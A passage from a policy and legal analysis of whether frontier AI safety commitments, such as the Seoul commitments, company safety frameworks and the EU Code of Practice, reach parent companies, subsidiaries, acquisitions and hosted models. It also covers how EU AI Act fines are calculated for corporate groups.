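So far the gap has been mostly theoretical, because the definition of frontier AI covers only general-purpose models. It leaves out a model that only drives cars or only predicts how molecules fit together. It would exclude AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures and interactions of biological molecules, even if Google DeepMind had built it alone. The gap is more likely to matter with Gemini, which Alphabet's report for 2024 said "teams across Alphabet" use. If Waymo built a frontier system on Gemini, Google would have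 had to assess the model's foreseeable uses and misuses, but nobody would have promised to assess Waymo's system.

The choice between "Google" and "Google DeepMind" also affects which government counts as the signatory's home government, which the commitments define as that of the country where it has its headquarters. TechRepublic gives Google's country as the US, but in its report on the Bletchley summit, *UK AI Safety Summit*, it calls Google DeepMind "U.K.-based". The home government would therefore be the US government if Google is the signatory, or the UK government if the lab is. Signatories should take input from home governments on their risk thresholds and share with them, as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. The practical difference is small because the text also allows sharing with other "trusted actors", but a British official asking for unpublished results on Gemini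 would have a stronger claim if the list had named the lab.

### Naver and Samsung

Naver has the opposite problem, because the parent signed but a subsidiary does the AI work. Until 2022 its AI unit, Clova, was a division of the kind Naver calls an "in-house independent company". In November of that year, Naver was preparing to move Clova into its subsidiary Naver Cloud, as Choi reported in *Naver AI Team Integrated into Naver Cloud... Expecting B2B Business Synergy*. Naver Cloud's own history lists the merger with Clova, and with the group's browser and translation teams, shortly before the release of HyperCLOVA X.

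Naver has credited HyperCLOVA X both to itself and to Naver Cloud. In the headline of a February press release, Naver (2023) announced that Naver Cloud had unveiled the model, but in July it called the same model its own "self-developed" AI. The technical report of April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, lists the author as the "Naver Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team". The project still seems to have been based at Naver Cloud in 2025, since *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (An, Bae and colleagues, 2025) marks two contributors as having done the work "while at Naver Cloud".

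If the Seoul promise covers only the named organisation, and "Naver" means the parent, it may have covered no models, the same flaw as in HoldCo's promise in the earlier example. That is a strong reason to reject the narrow reading here, since governments would hardly have sought an empty promise. The other two readings both cover HyperCLOVA X. The technical report also offers some evidence that the parent sets safety policy for the subsidiary, since it describes the team's red-teaming and collection of safety data as grounded in the "Naver AI Ethics Principles", which are on the parent's website. METR also lists the later safety framework under "Naver", not "Naver Cloud". Even so, if Naver Cloud released an untested frontier model, Naver might be the only one in breach, as HoldCo would be in the earlier example.

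Samsung too is a Korean group with a separately named research organisation, but Samsung Research is part of Samsung Electronics, the company that signed. The Korea Times' *Samsung joins AI race, unveiling own generative AI Samsung Gauss* (2023) calls it "the R&D unit of Samsung Electronics", and Samsung (2023) describes Gauss, a set of models for text, code and images, as developed in-house. Gauss is therefore Samsung Electronics' own model, and the only doubt is whether it was ever advanced enough to count as frontier AI.

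The list of signatories names only Samsung Electronics. An insurer, a shipbuilder and an IT services company, Samsung SDS, also share the Samsung name, but the list gives little support for extending the promise to them.

### When a signatory changes

The Seoul text has no provision for a signatory that buys another developer, sells its lab or wants to leave. The closest is a sentence that allows organisations' approaches to "evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. That sentence concerns methods of managing risk, but a signatory could perhaps stretch it to cover different rules for a newly bought subsidiary, though it would have to announce them.

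The British government can evidently change the list, as it did when it added the four organisations in February 2025. As of June 2026, its page showed no later update. By then one name was out of date because Zhipu had rebranded. The Future of Life Institute listed the company as "z.AI" in its November 2025 index.

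## The safety frameworks that followed Seoul

A company writing a safety framework has to decide whose models it covers, which the Seoul text left unclear. The published frameworks are therefore the best evidence of what each signatory thought it had promised, though some predate the commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the governments announced the commitments. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

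Two of the February documents covered less than the companies had promised. The draft from xAI (2025) applied to "future models not currently in development", so it excluded every version of Grok, the company's main model, that already existed or was in training. Meta's framework covered only models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the change log in the current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The February framework therefore excluded Meta models that equalled the best on the market, although the Seoul definition includes them. Both companies have since widened their definitions.

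The current versions are weaker evidence about the 2024 promise, because companies now write them partly for regulators. The February 2026 change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "aligning the scope" of the document to that of regulations. The December 2025 framework from xAI (2025) claims to comply with a California law on frontier AI, and its successor takes terms from the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps the two purposes in separate documents. It describes its older Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of that approach to specific legal obligations.

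### Who published a framework

In a comparison last updated on 9 December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks. The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

METR lists six organisations that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. More frameworks may have appeared since December, particularly as the EU's Code requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have one.

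Six of the eight parent companies on the Seoul list had published a framework, compared with five of the ten independent labs and none of the three Chinese developers. This pattern makes it harder to know what a signature covers, because a parent company's framework depends on a scope statement, which an independent lab's hardly needs.

METR checks whether each organisation on the Seoul list has published a policy for managing severe AI risks, and links to any it finds. It does not score the policies, and it warns that including one is not an endorsement. It also does not check whether a policy covers everything the signatory does, and it accepts one from either the lab, as with Google, or the parent company, as with Naver. A count of twelve therefore means that twelve signatories, or labs belonging to them, have published a policy, which may not cover all of the corporate group's models.

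### Names and scope statements

The table compares five signatories that have, or recently had, more than one business that might train or release a model. It uses the frameworks of Google DeepMind (April 2026), Microsoft (February 2026), Meta (April 2026) and xAI (June 2026), and the one Amazon wrote to follow up its Seoul promise.

| Signatory | Issuer | Models covered | Subsidiaries, purchased companies or others' models |
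|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind, though the text refers to "Google" | General-purpose models that "near or exceed those of other Google models" in ability | Others' models only as a comparison when judging risk |
| Amazon | Amazon | "Frontier models developed by Amazon" | No rule |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" | Others' models if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them |
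| Meta | Meta | Highly capable general-purpose models "that we are developing for deployment" | Instagram and WhatsApp appear as products; others' models only as a comparison |
| xAI | xAI LLC | "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok" | No rule |

None of the five frameworks has a rule specifically for subsidiaries, or for a developer that the group buys later. Four of them also don't define the company name, so "Amazon" or "we" in a framework is as vague as "Amazon" on the Seoul list. The fifth, xAI (2026), opens by naming a legal entity, "xAI LLC", while the previous version named only "xAI".

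The extra precision makes xAI's framework clearer but possibly narrower. SpaceX now owns xAI, and it described the legal and regulatory risks around Grok to investors in a stock market filing, according to *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026). The framework took effect a month after that report and does not mention SpaceX. Read literally, it would not apply to a frontier model that SpaceX's own engineers trained outside xAI LLC.

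Anthropic and OpenAI are simpler cases because each lab signed under its own name and wrote its own policy. METR's list had reached version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy by late 2026, and through all those versions the company that made the commitment has also trained the models. Nvidia, like Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, signed as a parent company, and METR lists its document, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, under Nvidia's name.

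### Google's lab and Google's products

Google is the clearest case of a company making a promise and its lab publishing the framework for it. The framework is on Google DeepMind's website, where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version as "our Frontier Safety Framework", so a reader might expect it to cover only what the lab does.

Google DeepMind seems to have written its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to cover the whole of Google, or at least with the whole of Google in mind. Apart from web addresses, the body of the document refers to Google and not to the lab. It describes the framework as part of Google's wider AI safety practices and relies on "Google's common security infrastructure" to protect model weights. One of its danger thresholds is a model that can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI.

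How this affects a product team depends on what the team does with the model. For example, the Gmail team might want a new AI feature.

- **They use Gemini unchanged.** The framework requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first release outside Google. If Gemini has already had one, the email feature does not need another.
- **They train Gemini further.** The framework treats the result as a version of the same model, because its basic abilities come from the same original training run. Google then decides whether the new version is meaningfully more capable, and whether the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Only if both are true does the framework call for a new full assessment.
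- **They train a model from scratch.** The framework applies if the model is general-purpose and its abilities come close to those of Google's other models. A small model that only sorts messages would be outside it.

The framework's definition of a frontier model does not depend on which team trained it, so the third case would count even if nobody at the lab were involved. The definition is also at least as broad as the one in the Seoul commitments. A Google model that matches the best in the industry must also match Google's own best, so any Google model that meets the Seoul test should meet the framework's too. If Google falls behind its rivals, the framework still covers its best models, while the Seoul commitments may not.

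The framework's weak point is authority over releases. Before a release that needs approval, "the appropriate governance function" has to find the remaining risk acceptable, but the framework does not identify that body or specify whether it belongs to the lab. The governance section is a single paragraph, which assigns responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. An outsider could not tell from the framework whose view would prevail if a product team and the lab disagreed about whether a model was safe to launch.

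The framework defines an external deployment as a release "to entities outside of Google", and an internal one as a release restricted to Google employees. Waymo belongs to Alphabet but is not part of Google, so giving it a new Gemini model before anyone else would seem to be an external deployment, which needs an assessment first unless Google judges the release to be low-risk. This is stricter than treating Waymo as part of Google, because the framework's safeguards against misuse are mandatory only for external deployments. But the framework has no rule for a model that Waymo trained itself, because that would not be a Google model.

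### How Meta, Amazon and Microsoft deal with their own teams

Meta is more explicit than Google about its product teams. It describes developing AI through both its research lab, FAIR, and "our product teams", which use AI in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and its advertising business. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide on deployment, and Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company. Instagram and WhatsApp were independent companies before Meta bought them, so Meta evidently considers at least some of its acquisitions to be covered.

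Meta's framework also covers products that change what a model can do. Meta promises a new public report when it releases an existing model with significant changes that make it materially more capable in a dangerous area, and its examples include tools for running code and for carrying out long research tasks. A product team could trigger that duty without training a model. This scope is close to that of the Seoul commitments, which apply to systems as well as models. Google's framework accounts for products less directly, by testing the model with the kind of additional software people are likely to build around it. xAI may run a smaller evaluation if connecting a model to its other systems materially increases the risk, but does not promise to.

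Amazon applies its framework to frontier models "developed by Amazon", whichever team develops them. The team that evaluates a model reports any result above a danger threshold to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before the model is released. Amazon also puts the framework under a company-wide governance programme, which it says is meant to make expectations and compliance visible across Amazon.

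In practice, Amazon's safety framework seems to be mostly about one family of models, Nova. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to a questionnaire published by the OECD, says that Amazon builds and uses AI "across many of its businesses" but concentrates on the Nova models, which Amazon assesses under the safety framework. Nova is the example Amazon gives, but this does not show that it would exempt a frontier model from elsewhere in the company.

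Microsoft's framework covers any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, as well as models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned. Executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Microsoft treats its own product teams much as it treats customers. The framework lists "teams at Microsoft" alongside outside developers among the "downstream actors" who receive information about a model's performance and responsible use. It does not mention GitHub or LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. If GitHub trained its own frontier model, the framework would probably cover it under the legal test, but only if "Microsoft" includes GitHub.

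### Other developers' models in the cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. On the natural reading of the Seoul text, these are not "their" models, so the promise does not cover them.

A cloud service that surrounds a hosted model with filters, customer checks and monitoring might count as the cloud company's own system, which the commitments would cover. The host is also the one that can see a customer misusing the model and cut off access. But this reading would make every large cloud company responsible for assessing every frontier model in its catalogue, and it is hard to believe that the signatories agreed to that without anyone mentioning it.

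The frameworks support the narrower reading. Amazon's promise not to deploy dangerous models without safeguards covers only models "developed by Amazon". Its framework's rules on testing, mitigation and governance include no procedure for models that Amazon only hosts. Under Microsoft's framework, hosting a model does not by itself trigger an assessment either, but changing it can.

Microsoft assesses a fine-tuned model, whether its own or another developer's, if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If another company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and Microsoft fine-tuned it for its own products, Microsoft's framework would apply once the fine-tuning passed 10²⁵ calculations. If the developer had not disclosed the original figure, Microsoft would use a default threshold of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so in this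 example the framework would apply after a third as much fine-tuning.

A third is a high bar. A company can change a model's behaviour considerably, including by weakening its refusals, with far less training than that. Microsoft would presumably reply that its other rules cover such changes. Its wider governance programme applies to less capable models as well as frontier ones, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a revised internal standard for the "models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy". According to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the standard has separate requirements for building a model and for deploying one. A hosted model can therefore come under a Microsoft rule, but not necessarily the one that requires testing for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft's answers to the OECD,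 in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, make the same distinction between requirements for AI in general and additional steps for highly capable models.

Microsoft once did more for one outside developer, OpenAI. In a 2023 statement on its safety policies, Microsoft described a joint board whose processes the two companies had established in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment in other products. A cloud company can therefore review another developer's frontier models if the developer cooperates. But OpenAI was an unusual partner because it was training its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the board.

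The gap matters less when the developer has its own framework. If Amazon hosts an Anthropic model, Anthropic's policy should already have governed the model's testing. The problem arises with a frontier model from a signatory that METR lists without a framework, such as Mistral or Zhipu, or from a developer that never signed. If the developer has no framework and the host's framework covers only its own models, a customer could use the model through a signatory's cloud although neither company had applied a safety framework to it.

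### Whether the lab should write the rule

Lab staff are the ones who can act on most of the risks, because they have the model while it is still in training and can test it repeatedly and change it. Google assesses versions of its models after rounds of further training, and Amazon evaluates its models during training and before release. A product team usually receives the model after most decisions about testing and changing it have been made. Lab staff also know which tests are worth running and what a bad result looks like.

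A rule for a whole company is also likely to be vaguer, since it has to make sense for spam filters and shopping recommendations as well as for frontier models. Microsoft gives this as a reason for keeping its frontier framework separate. It wants to catch highly capable models without "imposing requirements on less capable models", which its broader programme governs. If a single lab trains every frontier model in the group, a rule for that lab covers all of the group's frontier models.

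That last condition can fail if another unit starts training large models or the group buys a second lab, because a framework that applies only to the first lab would not cover either. The first lab also cannot keep the promise by itself. The weights of Google's models sit on Google's infrastructure, and misuse of a model often shows up in products that other teams run. If the lab finds a serious problem a week before a launch, it needs someone with authority over the product team to stop the launch.

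Naver has the opposite arrangement, in which a parent's framework covers a subsidiary's models, so authority is less of a concern. But the people who wrote the framework may be too removed from work on the models to know whether the subsidiary is following it.

A lab can write a framework that applies to its whole parent company, so the choice between a lab's framework and a company's is partly a false one. Amazon's framework leaves testing to specialists but gives senior leaders the final decision, and Meta gives two named officials authority over deployment while reviewing launches across the company. Google DeepMind could keep writing Google's framework under a similar arrangement, but it would need to add that the framework covers every frontier model developed by Google or any company Google controls, including later acquisitions, and name the person who can stop a launch.

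## The EU Code of Practice of 2025

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they have met those duties. Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still meet them, whereas no specific law backed the White House and Seoul commitments. A gap in the list of signatories is therefore less serious here, as long as the Act itself identifies the right company.

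Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. They correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires providers to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model. These providers must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. According to the Commission, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The Commission's AI Office supervises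 providers of general-purpose models.

### What signing changes

The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the Code "does not impose obligations". A signatory that follows the Code can cite this as evidence that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the company is following the Code. Providers that don't sign have to explain their own methods to the AI Office. The Commission suggests comparing those methods with the Code's measures one by one, and warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

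Signing the code does not by itself establish compliance. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a signature signals "intent to adhere". *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, goes further and says signatories benefit from a "presumption of compliance". The Commission itself says they "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance", which leaves it free to conclude that a signatory has not complied.

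Signing may also affect the size of a fine. The Act's rule on fines for these providers, *Article 101* (European Commission), requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when setting the amount. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines. But Article 101 does not limit commitments to reducing fines, and the Commission could perhaps treat a signatory that ignored the Code more harshly than a company that never signed.

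The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

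### How a provider signs

Providers sign the Code by filling in a form and emailing it to the AI Office, whereas the White House and Seoul commitments had no form to sign. The signer must be someone "with sufficient authority to bind the provider", and the European Commission gives a senior executive as an example. This rule mostly settles who can commit a company, which the White House and Seoul announcements left open.

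It is less clear whether the form asks for a legal entity's registered name or has room to add affiliates. The Commission's instructions for signing mention neither. They refer throughout to "the provider" in the singular, which suggests that each company signs for itself, but they do not rule out a parent signing for several subsidiaries if its executive has authority from each.

Companies that have no general-purpose model yet can also sign, because the Commission accepts any "potential future provider". A parent company such as HoldCo, which trains nothing, could therefore sign, and its signature would cover no models until it became the provider of one. Under the Seoul commitments, whether a parent's signature covered any models was a question of interpretation, but here the rules seem to allow a signature that covers none.

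A signatory may leave out whole chapters, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the corresponding duties. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and plans none may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The signing instructions call for a list of models only in this case. A provider of systemic-risk models does not have to list any, presumably because the Act already determines which models pose systemic risk.

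There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission does not set a notice period or say how to withdraw. For a later code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that a company withdraws by sending a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed, and loses the benefits of signing. A similar rule for the 2025 Code would make it harder for a new owner's junior staff to cancel a signature that the previous management had approved. Withdrawing does not change the company's duties under the Act.

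The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. If the text changes, the office will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a signature applies to only one version of the Code. The Commission has not explained what happens to a signatory that declines, though its old signature could hardly show compliance with measures it had refused.

### Which company is the provider

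The Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Someone therefore has to work out which person or body a brand name on a list refers to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published a week after the Code, give examples. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

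"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it only internally, but that use is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act would therefore still apply to a corporate group that let only its own companies use a model, if those companies depended on it to serve European customers.

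The table applies these rules to the invented group introduced at the beginning, assuming that only LabCo has signed the Code and that all the models reach the EU market.

| What happens | Provider of the model | Does LabCo's signature cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| LabCo trains a model and sells it under its own name | LabCo | Yes |
| AppCo trains a model and sells it under its own name | AppCo | No |
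| AppCo commissions a model from LabCo and sells it as AppCo's | AppCo | No |
| LabCo develops a model for itself, and AppCo builds it into an app | LabCo | Yes, but not AppCo's duties for the app |
| The same, but LabCo has clearly excluded the EU | AppCo | No |
| AppCo retrains LabCo's model with more than a third of the original computing power | AppCo, for the modified model | Only the original model |

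The fourth and fifth rows are based on how the guidelines treat a model that one company supplies to another outside the EU. According to a legal analysis on LexBlog, the developer remains the model's provider when its customer sells a product containing the model in the EU, unless the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, adds that the company selling the product can have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. LabCo's signature would not help AppCo meet those duties.

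The rule in the fifth row makes sense between unrelated companies, because a developer should not have to answer for a customer that ignored the terms of its licence. Within a group, the same rule would let HoldCo have LabCo license the model to AppCo for use outside the EU only, and then let AppCo sell it in the EU anyway. AppCo would become the provider, and LabCo's signature would no longer apply to that model. The Commission might well reject this arrangement, since the two companies would be pretending to disagree.

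The last row uses the one-third threshold that Microsoft borrowed for its safety framework. A company that exceeds it becomes the provider of the modified model only, and the Commission limits its documentation duties to the modification. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) has a recital to the same effect for signatories.

For a group, the third and fourth rows are the hardest to tell apart. An ordinary customer has a contract that shows whether it commissioned a model or bought access to an existing one. LabCo may have no such contract with AppCo. LabCo may train whatever HoldCo's management asks for, with HoldCo's money, and the finished model may be sold under a trademark that HoldCo owns. HoldCo, LabCo and AppCo would then each have some claim to be the provider.

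Under the guidelines, if several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. The rule suits universities and companies working together, and might also suit sister companies that divide up the training of one model, in which case the coordinator could be HoldCo.

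The definition settles some of the questions left over from Seoul. Google signed the Code as "Google", without mentioning Google DeepMind. If Google places Gemini on the market under its own name, it is the provider whether its lab is a division or a separate company, because the definition includes companies that have a model "developed" by someone else. Naver has not signed the Code. If HyperCLOVA X were sold in the EU, the provider would depend first on whether Naver or Naver Cloud sold it under its own name, not on which of them employed the researchers.

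The advantage of having a law behind the Code is that providers have legal duties even if they don't sign. For example, if Waymo, Google's sister company, trained a general-purpose model and released it in Europe, Google's signature would probably not cover the model, just as Google's Seoul promise would not. But Waymo would still have its own duties as a provider under the Act. It would miss only the benefits of signing, which it could get by signing for itself.

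The Act applies only to models on the EU market, so if AppCo released a model everywhere except the EU, neither the Act nor LabCo's signature on the Code would cover it. The Seoul commitments have no geographical limit, so a broad reading of LabCo's promise in Seoul could still cover that model.

### Responsibility inside a corporate group

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter also requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance, meaning an independent check. The provider must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the supervision of its "management bodies", and encourage a healthy attitude to risk.

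The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published on 28 October, analyses this commitment in detail. It concentrates on the first measure, which concerns allocating responsibilities, because it finds that this measure most needs clarification. Its summary describes the commitment as covering who "at a provider" is responsible, and does not mention parent or sister companies.

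The phrase "at a provider" is simple enough to apply to an independent lab. In a group, the provider might be LabCo, while HoldCo's board decides how many chips LabCo gets and whether to delay a launch. If the phrase excludes HoldCo's directors, LabCo has to give responsibility to people who don't control the resources that the commitment requires. If it includes them, the Code applies to a company that did not sign it. The report's method gives some support to the second reading, because it interprets the commitment partly by its purpose and by *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. A commitment on resources has little effect if it leaves out the people who allocate them. LabCo could also meet the commitment by getting a written undertaking from HoldCo to supply what it needs.

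The Code requires providers to have safety frameworks that describe how they allocate responsibilities. Such a description would fill the main gap in Google DeepMind's published framework, which refers to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller account in a separate document.

### The names on the list

The first list of signatories appeared on 1 August 2025. It included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but not Meta, which had announced on 18 July, the day the Commission published its guidelines, that it would not sign. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta was still bound by the Act, and a Meta subsidiary could still sign if it became a provider under its own name.

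The list has since become shorter. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, counted 29 signatories in February 2026. On 17 April the official list, on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 28 names plus xAI, which appears separately because it signed only one chapter. By 1 August the list had only 21 names plus xAI, and it was the same on 9 September.

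Eight names were no longer on the list of signatories: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new. None of the eight is known for training large general-purpose models, and all were off the list before the Commission's power to fine providers took effect on 2 August.

The European Commission gives no reason for the removals. The timing would fit companies withdrawing before enforcement started, or the AI Office deciding that some of them were not providers and were unlikely to become providers. When the Commission opened the Code for signing, it said that it would publish the signatures of "those signatories that agree", so a company might also have asked to come off the public list while remaining a signatory. The official page has no section for former signatories,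 so readers who see only the current version cannot tell that the eight were once listed.

The signatories are again listed mostly by brand, with "Google", "Amazon" and "Microsoft" in the same form as on the White House and Seoul lists. Seven companies are on all three lists: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and xAI signed in Seoul and then signed the Code, so nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed it. The other eleven, including Meta, Nvidia, Naver and Samsung Electronics, have not.

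Some names on the list plainly refer to only one company in a group. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, is a subsidiary of Swisscom, and it would be strange to conclude from its signature that Swisscom had signed too. This is a good reason to read the other names as covering only the provider, not its related companies.

The AI Office probably knows more about the companies' identities than the public list shows. It has the signed forms, and it can ask for a provider's model documentation. The Code's standard form for this documentation has a field for the "entity" alongside the model's name, version and release date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Most providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which presumably requires naming the company being represented. With little effort, the Commission could publish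 the legal names from these documents beside the brands, so that readers could see whether, for example, "Amazon" is the parent company or a subsidiary that runs its cloud business.

xAI's entry shows that two signatures on the same list can cover different things. It signed the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. Its name did not change on the list after SpaceX bought it.

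### The Signatory Taskforce

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce to discuss how companies should apply the Code. The office chairs it, and its members are signatories that chose to join. Most had joined by the time it began, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The taskforce must meet at least once a year, and it can comment on draft guidance and hear from outsiders.

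The Taskforce's rules of procedure, which the Commission calls the Vademecum, come with a list of members. The published descriptions of these rules do not explain whether a member represents a legal entity or its whole group, or what happens to a member's seat if another company buys it. This matters less for a discussion group than for the signature, but it could be awkward if two signatories came under the same owner and both kept a seat.

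The Taskforce could be a good place to agree on how the Code applies to corporate groups, because its members know how their companies divide up the work. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the meeting, on 17 July 2026, instead covered how to monitor models after release, what to tell copyright holders about the software that collects training data, and "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses let a company relax its own safety rules if a competitor has released something dangerous. The AI Office told members to use them only in exceptional circumstances.

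Under a marginal-risk clause, LabCo might cite a dangerous model released by its affiliate AppCo as a reason for releasing its own. A group should not be able to loosen its safety rules by pointing to its own behaviour. A rule that an affiliate never counts as a competitor would prevent this.

### Whose turnover limits the fine

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of "their annual total worldwide turnover" in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. If the provider is a subsidiary, the maximum fine depends on whether "their" means the provider alone or the whole group.

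Suppose LabCo is the provider and has a turnover of €200 million, while the Hold group as a whole has €20 billion. Three per cent of LabCo's turnover is only €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million, the fixed amount that applies when 3% of turnover is lower. If the group's turnover counted instead, the maximum would be €600 million, 40 times as much.

Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, is worded differently: as adopted in 2024, its percentage limits apply "if the offender is an undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can consist of several companies, so a parent and the subsidiary it controls may count as one. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied that meaning to the upper limit for data-protection fines, where the legislation itself refers to competition law.

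Article 101 omits the word "undertaking", perhaps because the legislators meant the provider's own turnover and would otherwise have used the broader word, as they did in Article 99. However, Article 99 also applies to offenders that are not businesses and have no turnover, so it may use the word only to distinguish businesses from other offenders. The legislators may have left it out of Article 101 because they assumed that every provider of a general-purpose model was a business. Article 101 also requires fines to be "dissuasive", and €15 million would not deter a group with a turnover of €20 billion.

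The literal reading seems slightly stronger, because the Act consistently treats the provider as a particular person or body. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions would argue for it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under Article 101, so it will probably decide the question if the Commission bases a fine on the group's turnover.

The literal reading would give corporate groups a reason to make a subsidiary with little revenue the provider. The definition of a provider limits this. If AppCo sells the model to the public under its own name and earns the revenue, there is a good argument that AppCo is the provider, in which case its turnover is the one that counts.

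The European Commission's procedural rules for these cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do not clarify this. The Commission adopted them on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August. They do not define turnover or mention parent companies, corporate groups or successors. The word "undertakings" appears only in rules about the outside lawyers and experts who may see confidential documents. Shared ownership matters only when the Commission checks whether an expert it wants to hire is independent of the provider.

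Every step of the procedure concerns the provider. The Commission asks the provider for access to the model, sends it the preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. Anyone who replies for the provider needs written proof of authority to act for it, a stricter requirement than the one for signing the Code. The Commission can also ask for access to the servers that host the model. If a sister company owns them, the provider has to arrange access, which should be easy because the parent company can order it.

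A change of ownership can make it unclear which company the Commission can fine. The Commission can fine "a specific provider" only for its own conduct, and only within five years of that conduct or, if it continues, of the day it ends. If HoldCo sells LabCo's shares, LabCo is still the same provider and the Commission can still fine it. If HoldCo instead moves LabCo's models and staff to AppCo and then closes LabCo, the company that broke the rules no longer exists. In competition cases, the EU courts have sometimes allowed the company that took over a business to be fined for that business's earlier conduct. The Commission could ask them to do the same here, but AppCo could argue that the rules do not allow it.

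## Whether a promise reaches parents, sister companies and later purchases in law

The AI Act can impose duties on a company that has signed nothing. Where no such statute applies, one company's signature binds the rest of its corporate group only if a general rule of law makes it do so. The most likely sources of such a rule are contract law, US consumer law and the rules on what happens to a company's obligations when someone buys it.

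### Contracts and who can sign them

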